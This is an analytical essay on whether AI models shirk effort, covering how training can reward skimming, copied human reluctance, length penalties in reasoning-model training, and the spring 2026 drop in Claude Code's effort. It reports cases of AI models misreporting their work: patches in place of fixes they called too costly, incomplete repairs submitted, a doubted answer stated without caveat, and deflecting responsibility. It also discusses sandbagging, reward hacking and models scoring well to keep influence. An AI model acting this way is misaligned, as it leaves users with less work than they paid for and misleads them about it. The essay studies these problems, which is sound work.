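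*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) develops this into a way of predicting what training will produce. It uses the term "cognitive pattern" for any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. One of its examples, taken from Turner, is a pattern that makes a robot reach for rubbish when it sees some nearby. If reaching for rubbish leads to high reward, training gives that pattern more influence over what the robot does, even if the robot doesn't enjoy tidying or know that anyone is scoring it.

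Low effort can spread in the same way. Suppose that a model in training sometimes reads a whole file before answering a question about it, and sometimes skims. Without a token limit, reading the whole file gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and skimming 85 percent. But the developer sets a limit, and one attempt in ten at reading the whole file hits it and scores nothing. Reading the whole file then succeeds in only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of attempts, so training makes skimming more common. A user who later runs the model without the limit gets fewer right answers than if it had learned to read the whole file.

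All five premises are still true of this model. It isn't tired, it saves nothing for itself and it doesn't pay for its tokens. It skims because skimming scored higher in training. A length penalty would intentionally have a similar effect.

The same mechanism can produce hard work. If skimming gave the right answer only half the time, training would still clearly favor careful reading despite the limit. One reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's post remarked that slowness counts against a pattern in this way only if it lowers the reward. So the reply shows that a model can acquire an effort cost without benefiting from saving effort. Whether a particular model has acquired one depends on what its developer scored, how strictly, and on which tasks.

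### Habits and goals

If training has made a model skim, it may do so out of something like habit, with certain kinds of files triggering skimming because skimming them used to score well. Or it may skim in pursuit of a goal, such as saving tokens or passing a check, because it expects skimming to achieve that goal. The habit is a trait that training rewarded, but pursuing a goal also requires the model to represent an outcome and choose actions by whether they lead to it.

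Training alone often can't separate the two. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of AI that would all score as well as possible in the same training. The first pursues reward itself, or something closely tied to it. The second has some long-term aim of its own and scores well to keep its influence until it can act on that aim. The third has a collection of narrower drives and habits that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour together. The second might hold back effort to mislead the people testing it, which would be sandbagging rather than shirking. The first could come to skim because it expects skimming to be rewarded, and the third because skimming was rewarded in the past.

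The difference matters when circumstances change, which is why Mallen thinks people should ask about motives even when two models behave identically in training. If the skimming model is told that tokens are free today and that an expert will check every line, it has a reason to read properly if it was skimming to save tokens or pass checks. A model that skims out of habit may carry on as before, unless training has also tied the habit to cues such as the mention of a check. The experiment isn't decisive, because the model might also take the announcement as an instruction to be careful.

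Researchers haven't settled which of the two is more likely. Turner expected that training wouldn't make reward a system's main goal. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when it would, and suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Mallen and Shlegeris give the intuitive reason that a habit of skimming log files gets stronger only in tasks with log files, while a general tendency to work out what the scorer rewards can get stronger in every task. They also point out that developers may use only a handful of scoring methods, in which case a few narrow habits could be enough to score well.

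Shirking requires a goal on the strict reading, while on the loose reading a habit is enough if it exists because low effort scored better in training. The loose reading seems adequate for explaining where a shortfall came from, but the strict one matters for fixing it. The economist's remedies (a bonus, an inspection, a better log) work on the repairer because he anticipates them. They would work the same way on a model with a suitable goal, but a habit might not change until the developer used the bonus or the inspection in further training.

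### Copied reluctance

Another reply to the no-incentive argument is that a model could pick up reluctance to work from human writing, which it learns from in the first stage of training. People often write that a job is too big, that a proper repair will take weeks, or that a temporary fix will do for now. They have good reason to say so, because their time is scarce, but a model could learn to say the same things without sharing that reason.

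One user of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 described behavior that looks like shirking. The model would correctly identify how to fix a structural problem in a program, say that the change was too large, too expensive or too slow, and apply a patch that left the cause in place. When the user made it undo the patch, it carried out the proper fix, usually in less time than the patch had taken. This is an anecdote, and the user published no records of the sessions. People also remember striking failures better than routine successes. The second attempt may have been quicker because the model had already studied the problem during the first.

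*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026), a similar account by another user, describes an agent that could sometimes find the root cause of a bug but would then often say that fixing it was a lot of work and that it would rather do the simplest fix. The user didn't think the agent was incapable of doing better.

If the first user's description is accurate, the model wasn't saving effort, since the patch took longer than the repair. It behaved as if it had avoided the repair because it had read that such repairs take much longer than they do. By contrast, a habit that spread because it used fewer tokens should still use fewer tokens in situations like those in training.

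Research on time estimates gives this reply some indirect support. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long they would take on each of 68 tasks, then timed them. Typical estimates were about six times too long for GPT-5 and nearly four times too long for GPT-4o. These models predicted tens of seconds to minutes for tasks that took less than ten seconds. Garikaparthi's explanation is that models learn from their training text how long tasks take people, but have no access to their own speed. Two smaller models, however, typically gave estimates that were too short.

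Newer models' time estimates seem to reflect that they are faster than people. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long various tasks would take. Fable's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding one program from scratch, Fable estimated eight hours for itself and 4,000 for a person. In the main study, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their median running times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes respectively. Most forecasts were too long, but for Astra and Fable 5.1 the average excess was only 30 to 40 percent.

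The idea that a model simply mistakes itself for a slow human worker fits GPT-5 better than it fits Astra or Fable 5.1. But a model that gives a sensible estimate when asked could still repeat a familiar excuse in the middle of a task. To find out, researchers would need to compare how long models say a fix will take with how long it takes them, across many cases and not only those that drew complaints.

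Reluctance that a model copies from human text doesn't clearly meet the effort-cost condition. Effort was a burden to the people who wrote the text, and this influenced what they wrote and therefore what the model learned, but the model's own scoring may not penalize effort. If later training rewards only good results, it should gradually remove any reluctance that makes results worse. If the reluctance survives, either the scoring doesn't detect the difference in results or something else is rewarding the reluctance.

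### Laziness and deceit together

A computational physicist has argued that training can reward laziness, deceit and flattery at once. The argument begins with a researcher who wants to breed mice that are good at solving mazes, but who can't see into the maze and knows only how quickly the cheese disappears. Some mice squeeze through weak points in the walls and record the best times, so the researcher breeds from them and discards the mice that can solve mazes. If the researcher blocks one gap, the mice use another.

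The physicist thinks AI companies are in a similar position. Computing is expensive and customers dislike waiting, so if two models seem equally good, a company will probably drop the one that costs twice as much to train and takes twice as long to answer. But a model can seem good without being good, so one that uses little computing and presents its work well can beat one that does the work properly. Laziness and deceit therefore reinforce each other, because a shortcut helps a model only if the result looks finished.

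This comes closer to the economist's idea of shirking than copied reluctance does. The company bears a cost of effort and passes it on through its choice of model, and the shortfall is hard to see. This also implies that low effort should be most common where work is hardest to check. In mathematics, where a program can verify a proof, a model that fakes its work should soon lose out to one that doesn't.

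The weak point in the physicist's case is that it counts several different things as laziness. One example is a robot claw that was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged its attempts through a camera, and it learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The claw learned this trick first because it was simpler than grasping, but that doesn't mean the claw used less energy or that its training penalized effort. This is a case of reward hacking, and some reward hacks take a great deal of work. Much of the physicist's other evidence concerns flattery, tests whose answers the models had already seen, and users who overrate AI, all of which bear on deceit more than on effort.

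The physicist concludes that lazy AI systems won't go to the trouble of taking over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, doubt that laziness would last in a very capable system. In their example, a person who hates work gets the chance to build a servant who will do all of it forever. A lazy person would want to build the servant, and the servant needn't be lazy. They add that a smarter agent can change more of the world with the same small effort.

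They accept that developers could train a model to talk and act as if it were easily satisfied, but they expect this to be a "surface patch". They think planning that pushes towards an outcome is structurally simpler than planning that pushes a little, avoids pushing too hard, and never builds anything that pushes harder. So they predict that laziness would disappear as developers trained the system for very difficult work or as it began to modify itself. They also think companies have little reason to preserve laziness, because hard-working agents are more profitable.

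This is a prediction about systems far more capable than a person, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no experiment to support it. The story of the servant also assumes that the lazy agent has the goal of avoiding work and looks for ways to achieve it. A model that merely tends to stop early has no such reason to build a servant. Their point about profit applies more directly to present-day models. Customers complain when an agent leaves work unfinished, and developers can train against any shortfall they can detect. The shortfalls most likely to remain are those that customers don't notice and the scoring doesn't detect.

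### Which premises survive

Four of the premises hold up well for current language models. A model doesn't tire of a task, and it gains no leisure, pay or other work by cutting one short. Somebody else does pay for the computing, but this supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Whoever pays can make training favour cheaper work, and the model may then behave as if it paid part of the bill itself. So even if every premise is true, it doesn't follow that effort costs a model nothing.

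This leaves two of the five conditions for shirking open, the effort cost and the response to incentives. Training could have created an effort cost, but establishing that for a given model requires evidence that doing less scored better. The user who made Claude undo its patch gave it an order, and such anecdotes don't show that the model would have chosen differently if it had expected an inspection. The anecdote does suggest that the model had the capacity, since it eventually managed the proper fix. The remaining two conditions, that the principal wanted more effort and could see that it was missing, depend on the job and on who was checking it, not on whether the model gets tired or earns wages.

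## Reasoning models trained to use fewer tokens

Developers sometimes deliberately make effort count against a model by penalizing length in training. In those cases we know the model was penalized for effort, but it's harder to tell whether the resulting answers are shorter than anyone wanted.

### Why developers penalise length

*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, quotes two people who attribute the problem to cost. Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, says that models learned to write long answers because the people grading them thought long answers looked more thorough. But these answers cost more to produce and raised users' bills, so developers began to reward concise ones. When developers overdo this, Singhal says, models quietly start doing less than users asked for. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that companies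 train models not to use too much computing, "for obvious economic reasons", and that this can conflict with users' instructions.

Neither of them offers evidence about a particular model. Bengio also uses "laziness" for reward hacking in general, such as making up research results because that is easier than doing the research, and a model can learn to do that without any penalty on length. But developers' reports confirm the economic motive. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), which describes a model that went on sale in September 2026, calls the number of output tokens a key determinant of what it costs to serve customers. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a more immediate reason to shorten reasoning, because the small coding agent they were training at Microsoft reasoned at greater length each round until further training became expensive. They added a length penalty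 from the third round on.

Human graders can't be the whole explanation for reasoning models' long outputs, because a program often checks their answers. These models tend to write a lot because extra reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer, and training without a length penalty doesn't discourage the useless part. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that DeepSeek-R1 and another model wrote more than 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?" Users who have to wait for such an answer, and perhaps pay for it, would also want a length penalty.

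### The last token worth writing

Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the developer deducts λ for each token. If *A*(*L*) is the model's accuracy when it writes *L* tokens, its average score is

*A*(*L*) − λ*L*

One more token raises this score as long as it adds more than λ to accuracy. Training therefore pushes the model towards the length at which the last token adds exactly λ, or *A*′(*L*) = λ. If more reasoning always helps a little, that length is shorter than the one with the highest accuracy. Holmström's agent, who gets a share of what he produces, uses the same rule to decide when to stop working.

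Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) at Amazon's cloud business use the same formula in *e1* and call it the net reward. They regard it as the right measure of a model's performance from an economic point of view, with λ as the cost of a token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* derives the same stopping rule to justify the penalty its developers used.

To illustrate the rule with invented curves, suppose accuracy is 0.9 − 0.5exp(−*L*/1000) on an easy problem and 0.9 − 0.5exp(−*L*/4000) on a hard one. On both problems, the model is right 40 percent of the time without reasoning and approaches 90 percent as it reasons longer, but the hard problem takes four times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy.

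Write *s* for the 1,000 or 4,000 in the formula. Then *A*′(*L*) is (0.5/*s*)exp(−*L*/*s*), and setting it equal to λ gives

*L* = *s* ln(0.5/(*s*λ))

with accuracy 0.9 − *s*λ. If λ is 0.0001, so that 10,000 tokens cancel out one right answer, the easy problem gets about 1,609 tokens and an accuracy of 0.80. The hard one gets only about 893 tokens and an accuracy of 0.50. If λ rises to 0.000125, the hard problem gets no reasoning at all and the model just guesses, while the easy one still gets almost 1,400 tokens.

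Now suppose that a user would deduct 0.00001 per token, a tenth of what the developer deducted. She would want the model to use about 10,100 tokens on the hard problem, for an accuracy of 0.86. With her deduction, the short answer is worth 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49 on average and the long one 0.86 − 0.10 = 0.76, so she loses 0.27 when the model gives the short one. She loses less on the easy problem, about 0.07.

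Kleinman and colleagues object that a fixed λ penalises hard tasks too heavily. Giving the hard problem fewer tokens than the easy one would suit a user who would give up a right answer to save 10,000 tokens and who cares equally about both problems, even though it looks perverse. The first tokens spent on the hard problem add only a quarter as much accuracy as the first tokens spent on the easy one. The allocation is wrong if the hard answer is worth more to the user, or if λ penalises each token more heavily than she would.

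In real models, accuracy doesn't always rise with length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 models, reasoning length affected accuracy mainly on questions that a model gets right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On those, accuracy was highest near the average length of the model's correct answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or much longer. The drop at longer lengths may partly be because attempts run long when they are going badly. But if long reasoning sometimes causes errors, a length penalty can make the model's reasoning both shorter and more accurate.

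The λ in the reward formula may also be a poor guide to how heavily training penalizes effort. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average, then divides by the spread of scores in the group. If all the attempts are right, their scores differ only because of length, and dividing by the spread makes that difference count as much as the difference between right and wrong does on other problems. This is probably how Xiang and colleagues cut a model's token use by about half with a coefficient of one ten-millionth, at which 2,000 tokens lower the score by at most 0.0002 of the reward for a right answer. Kim and colleagues avoid the effect by discarding problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.

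### How penalties treat hard problems

Much of the research on length penalties aims to shorten answers to easy questions without making answers to hard ones worse. In *Not All Tokens Matter*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) criticise an early method, O1-Pruner, for assuming that every answer should be shorter, and prefer to penalise only the tokens that contribute little to the final answer. Most other researchers have changed when the penalty applies or how large it is.

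One way is to penalise only successful attempts. Since a model succeeds less often on hard problems, it incurs the penalty less often on them. Another is to scale the penalty by the model's success rate on the problem, which is the idea behind Xiang and colleagues' Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP). We can apply both rules to the invented curves, keeping λ at 0.0001. For the scaled penalty, we treat the success rate as fixed during each round of training.

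| Rule | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on every attempt | 1,609 tokens, accuracy 0.80 | 893 tokens, accuracy 0.50 |
| Penalty on successful attempts only | 1,648 tokens, accuracy 0.80 | 2,032 tokens, accuracy 0.60 |
| Penalty scaled by success rate | 1,810 tokens, accuracy 0.82 | 2,660 tokens, accuracy 0.64 |
| What the user with a price of 0.00001 wants | 3,912 tokens, accuracy 0.89 | 10,103 tokens, accuracy 0.86 |

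Either change gives the hard problem more tokens than the easy one and hardly affects the easy one. But with either change, the user still gets far less than she wants on the hard problem, because the basic rate is ten times too high for her.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, compared a uniform length penalty with one that weakens as answers get longer. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 3,200 grade-school word problems and also tested it on harder ones. The uniform penalty, from Arora and Zanette's earlier work, scores each right answer by its length relative to other answers to the same question, so the pressure to be brief is as strong on long problems as on short ones. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, it cut the average answer from 12,816 tokens to 9,721, and accuracy fell from 54.7 to 48.7 percent. Their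 own version gives right answers a bonus that shrinks with length, so that saving 100 tokens adds a lot to the bonus for a short answer but very little for a long one. It used even fewer tokens, 9,056, and scored 55.7 percent.

The AIME has only 30 problems, so six points is less than two problems, though the model tried each one ten times. On the grade-school problems, both penalties lowered accuracy, from 92.6 percent with 1,629 tokens to 89.2 percent with 226 under the uniform penalty and 90.1 percent with 218 under the other. Ling and colleagues also tried asking the original model to write as little as possible. On the AIME, its accuracy fell to 49.7 percent and its answers got longer.

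ALP seems at first to have done better. Training with ALP cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's token use on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 2,326 to 646, while accuracy fell from 81 to 80 percent. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME combined, token use fell from 3,906 to 2,254 and accuracy rose from 22 to 24 percent. Before training, the model used 2.4 times as many tokens on problems it found hard as on those it found easy, and afterwards it used 5.35 times as many.

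But Xiang and colleagues cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, which puts a model that writes long answers at a disadvantage. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so most of its attempts must have reached the limit or come close. Under the same limit, another of their starting models scored 72 percent on MATH-500 before ALP training and 81 percent after. Ling and colleagues tested that starting model with a limit of more than 37,000 tokens, and it scored 82.9 percent. ALP training let the model do nearly as well within the tight limit as it had with the much looser one, which is useful, but it probably didn't make the model better at mathematics.

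The simplest penalty is truncation, in which an answer longer than a fixed limit scores nothing. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trained DeepSeek-R1-7B at NVIDIA with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then tested it with a limit of 32,000. Its average length over five mathematics tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five. They believe earlier attempts at truncation lost accuracy because of the training algorithm rather than the limit. One of their unsuccessful runs settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000 and the reward did not favour answers shorter than that. They think easy problems, which the model could already answer briefly, had come to dominate the training. A model can therefore end up doing less than even its developer intended.

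### Failed attempts

It also matters whether failed attempts are penalized for their length. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, every failure scores 0, however long it is. A successful attempt scores 1 if it uses at most *N* tokens, and 1 − α ln(*n*/*N*) if it uses a larger number *n*, where α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty is logarithmic, going from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens lowers the score by the same amount as going from 5,000 to 10,000, as long as *N* is no more than 5,000.

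The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a stricter scheme for Beam, a large coding model with downloadable weights. The penalty is the same for every token and applies to failed attempts too. If a judge catches the model cheating, the attempt scores the same as an honest failure of equal length. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a penalty that starts only as an answer nears the maximum length. The penalty is reduced for right answers to hard problems, but wrong answers always receive it in full.

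Penalising failures saves a lot of computing, because models often repeat the same reasoning on problems they can't solve. DeepSeek-R1-7B took an average of 736 reasoning steps in its failed attempts at AIME problems and only 245 in its successful ones. After Liu and colleagues' training, those averages fell to 131 and 108. But if the penalty for a failure grows with each token used, a quick failure scores higher than a slow one. The model then scores best by giving up at once on problems that look hopeless, which may include some it could have solved.

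Kim and colleagues recorded how often their agent gave up without that incentive. They attributed 90.8 percent of its failures on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, to faulty reasoning and 7 percent to stopping too soon. A few failures came late in long attempts, when the agent had understood the task and found the right files. In nearly all of these, it submitted a repair that it had described as incomplete, often after judging the task too hard. This looks much like shirking, but the penalty may not have contributed to it, since there is no matching breakdown for an agent trained without the penalty. Kim and colleagues say that the penalty limited the growth in tokens "without noticeably degrading performance", and the agent's score rose from 39.4 to 61.5 percent over its whole training.

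### Effort as a setting

A single penalty gives every user the same trade-off. Developers can instead train a model at several levels of effort and let the user choose. Kleinman and colleagues tell their model, e1, what percentage of effort to spend. An attempt scores nothing if it exceeds a limit based on this percentage and the average length of the model's right answers to the same problem. Hard problems therefore get higher limits. On mathematics tests, the version with seven billion parameters matched its original accuracy with about a third of the tokens, and the largest version did so with about half.

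They also tested fixed penalties on a small model. With λ at 0.001, answers fell below 2,000 tokens on every test and accuracy dropped sharply. At 0.0001, the rate in the invented example, answers got shorter and accuracy went up. At that rate, accuracy fared better on real problems than in the invented curves, perhaps because the model had been wasting so many tokens.

Beam's effort setting determines how many tokens an attempt may use, and an attempt that runs out gets no credit for being correct. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training penalizes length, and the penalty shrinks exponentially as the requested effort rises from 1 to 100. Customers choose between "low", "high" and "max", which stand for 50, 75 and 100. Because an exponential never reaches zero, training penalizes length even at "max", but the total deduction is capped, and tokens beyond the cap add nothing to it.

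Raising DeepSeek's setting from 25 to 100 made answers two to three times as long on all eight of its reasoning tests, but the gains in accuracy varied widely. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, so low effort makes sense there for nearly everybody. On MathArena Apex 2025, a set of very hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 25.3 to 65.6 percent as the average answer grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100. The extra 57,000 tokens per problem added an average of 0.403 right answers, so the highest setting is worthwhile only for someone who values a right answer at more than about 141,000 tokens. The user in the invented example values one at 100,000, and so should not use it.

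### Waste and work

If a model writes far less and does just as well, the missing tokens were presumably waste, and leaving them out isn't shirking. The best evidence of waste so far comes from Liu and colleagues' results with DeepSeek-R1-7B, whose accuracy held up on five tests under a generous token limit. But the model was also practising mathematics during the training. It might have become still more accurate with the same practice and no limit, in which case the limit removed some useful reasoning as well as waste.

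| Penalty | Test | Accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, tested by Ling and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 54.7%, 48.7% | 12,816, 9,721 |
| Weaker on long answers, Ling and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 54.7%, 55.7% | 12,816, 9,056 |
| Scaled by success rate, Xiang and colleagues (4,096-token limit) | MATH-500 | 81%, 80% | 2,326, 646 |
| Scaled by success rate, Xiang and colleagues (4,096-token limit) | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22%, 24% | 3,906, 2,254 |
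| Truncation, DeepSeek-R1-7B, Liu and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 55.4%, 55.6% | 13,241, 3,230 |
| Truncation, Nemotron-8B, Liu and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 66.4%, 63.5% | 9,899, 3,867 |

The last row shows the same method on a stronger model, with a limit of 6,000 tokens. The model's AIME score fell by almost three points, though it improved slightly on three of the other tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training problems, which they think were too easy for this model. They recovered the loss by taking only the largest changes from the training, scaling them down, and adding them to the original model. This mixture scored 66.7 percent on AIME with 5,013 tokens, so about half of the original model's tokens on that test seem to have been unnecessary.

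When a model is trained to use fewer tokens, the first to go tend to be repetition and failed searches, and after that each cut loses some accuracy. *REA-RL* (2025) reports that under a plain length reward, accuracy began to fall once answers were shorter than 70 percent of their original length, a sign that the model "begins to remove meaningful steps". Liu and colleagues found that once they had fixed their training algorithm, switching to a different penalty no longer made answers both shorter and more accurate, but only improved one while worsening the other.

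*StartLux-Decision* (2026) gives an example from a family of models that make decisions. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning and brought accuracy on one test down to 52.9 percent. Removing the length penalty raised accuracy to 61.7 percent, but about a third of the answers were then unfinished at a limit of 4,096 tokens. The developers settled on a budget of 3,072 tokens, which left about a tenth unfinished. Accuracy still fell by 3.4 points on problems that had previously taken between 2,048 and 4,095 tokens.

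Training a model to use fewer tokens can be harmless on the training problems but hurt its performance elsewhere. Kleinman and colleagues trained e1 only on mathematics, but its answers got shorter in other subjects too. With fewer tokens, it did at least as well as before on questions from the law school admission test, but worse on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Some of the tokens it dropped had been useful in the subjects where it did worse, although they had mostly been waste in mathematics. Users may therefore get less effort than anyone intended on kinds of work that the developer never scored.

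Accuracy scores can also fail to show what shorter reasoning leaves out. Xiang and colleagues counted phrases in the reasoning of their 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after ALP training. Answers became about half as long, and phrases of planning and repetition also fell by roughly half. But words such as "check" and "verify" fell by two thirds, from 7.1 per answer to 2.4. Word counts are a crude measure of checking, and the lost checks evidently made little difference on these tests. They could matter more to someone who can't look up the right answer afterwards. And if the score doesn't cover part of a task, effort on that part adds nothing to the reward in training, so even a tiny length penalty discourages it.

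### Whose price it is

A length penalty is the clearest case so far of an effort cost in a model's training, and there is good evidence that it changes behaviour. It is also easy to show that a model could do more, since the same model often does better at a higher effort setting. Whether anybody wanted more effort at its price depends on whose price λ represents.

If λ, the penalty per token, matches the rate at which the principal would trade accuracy for fewer tokens, the model is economising as instructed. Kleinman and colleagues illustrate this with the time limits of real exams. Candidates get 12 minutes for each AIME problem, three for each problem in the easier AMC, and perhaps one for a problem like those in MATH-500. They therefore set the penalty per token for the AIME at a twelfth of the penalty for MATH-500. The best number of tokens then differed a great deal between the exams,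 but the best effort setting was nearly the same. A candidate who leaves an AIME problem after 12 minutes may well get it wrong, and nobody would call that shirking. Likewise, a model hasn't necessarily shirked just because it could have given a more accurate answer.

If λ is higher than the user's price, she gets less reasoning than she would have chosen. This is more likely when she pays a flat subscription, because each extra token costs the provider money but only makes her wait a little longer. When she pays by the token, a penalty may keep her from paying for wasted tokens. Many models serve both kinds of customer after the same training, so one λ can be too high for some users and too low for others. An effort setting reduces this mismatch if the user knows about it and its top level is high enough for her. An operator can also lower effort after training, as Anthropic did with Claude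 Code in spring 2026.

She may not be able to tell that she got too little. For example, when e1 worked at 50 percent effort on an AIME problem about colouring the corners of an octagon, it reached a probability of 9/64 and wrote in its reasoning "But I'm not sure." It then gave 73 as its answer without mentioning the doubt, so a user who saw only the final answer would have had no warning. The right answer was 371. Kleinman and colleagues don't show what the model wrote for the same problem at full effort, so more reasoning might not have helped.

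It's less clear that such a model responds to incentives as a shirker does. In another version of their experiment, Kleinman and colleagues told a small model how many points it would get for a right answer, from one to five. After training, it used more tokens and was more often right when more points were available, much as a repairer might work harder for a bigger bonus. But training had allowed the model longer answers for higher point values, so the point value worked like any other effort setting. The result satisfies the loose reading of the incentive condition but gives little support to the strict one.

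Suppose the repairer works for a company that docks his pay for every minute he spends on a boiler. The householder has paid the company for a thorough service but gets a quick look. The repairer is following his employer's terms, and if the householder knew about them, she would complain to the company. The developer is in the company's position when it penalizes the model more heavily for effort than the user would. The developer, not the model, keeps the money saved by cutting work that the user wanted and can't easily check.

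## The drop in Claude Code's effort in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming with its Claude models. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands in the user's project, often for half an hour or more without help. In spring 2026, many users complained that it had become lazy. Anthropic eventually attributed the complaints to three changes it had made to the product, including a deliberate cut in the default effort setting. A company may therefore be able to shirk through a model that is only following its settings.

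In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with effort set to high. From 9 February, the default was "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium for some subscribers, and its *Changelog* (2026) described medium as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". The next day's version began to show the effort level on screen. Over the following week, Anthropic stopped showing users the model's reasoning.

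### What the logs recorded

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip maker AMD, posted a complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. She wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". She based this on 6,852 Claude Code sessions from 30 January to 1 April, which contained 234,760 tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files, edit them or run programs. A copy of her report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), gives the full figures.

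| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In the first period, Claude typically read the file it was going to change, then related files and tests, before making a small edit. By mid-March it often read only the file itself, or nothing. It sometimes inserted new code between a function and the comment describing it. It also rewrote whole files about twice as often, which is quicker than a precise edit but more likely to disturb something else.

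A script also searched Claude's messages for phrases such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point". If it found one, it stopped Claude from finishing and told it to carry on. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and had never fired before. Many of the phrases it caught were denials of responsibility, such as "not caused by my changes".

The report also estimated how much Claude was reasoning, even after Anthropic had hidden the text. Each block of reasoning comes with a code called a signature. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the reasoning. The estimated median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After 12 March it was about 600.

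### Anthropic's explanations

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub within days and posted the same reply on the forum Hacker News under the username bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned. It also meant that stored transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, which could mislead anyone analysing them, including Claude. He thought adaptive thinking and the move to medium effort, which he dated to 3 March, could have affected the reasoning. He said that Anthropic had announced the lower setting in a dialog box and that anyone who wanted more reasoning could raise it. He added that the company would test high effort as the default for business customers.

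Anthropic published a fuller account on 23 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes.

| Change | Dates | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits and lower token use | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper restarts | A bug kept deleting it on every turn |
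| Word limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon complained, and Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium. Anthropic now calls the change to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

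A change meant to save tokens introduced the bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block on every turn after that. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. The deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users used up their allowances unusually fast.

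The system prompt, the standing instructions that the product gives the model, limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested this instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. It ran more tests during its investigation, and one of them showed the 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7.

The lower default lasted about two weeks longer for individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans than the table suggests. According to the changelog, the new default of 7 April applied to business customers and to people who used Claude through an API key or a cloud service. Anthropic's release notes for 20 to 24 April list the same change for Pro and Max subscribers.

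### What the dates rule out

Anthropic's three changes explain much less of Laurenzo's data than people have assumed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says her symptoms closely match the three causes. Writing in Fortune in July, Nolan attributed the laziness Laurenzo described partly to the attempt to make Claude more concise. But that attempt, a word limit, came two weeks after her complaint. The bug could have affected only the last week of her data, and the main comparison ends on 23 March, before the bug began.

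The remaining explanation is the lower default, but most of the decline came before Anthropic changed the setting on 4 March. Claude read 5.2 files per edit in the week of 9 February and 2.8 the week after. The estimated length of its reasoning had fallen by two thirds by late February and hardly changed afterwards. The lower default may have made matters worse, since reads per edit fell further, to 1.7 in the week of 16 March, but it can't have started the decline.

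Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking fit the timing better. The "good" period began on 30 January, before the release of Opus 4.6, so it presumably includes sessions with an earlier model. Some of the drop could come from the change of model, or from letting the new model choose how much to reason. Laurenzo's figures can't separate these possibilities.

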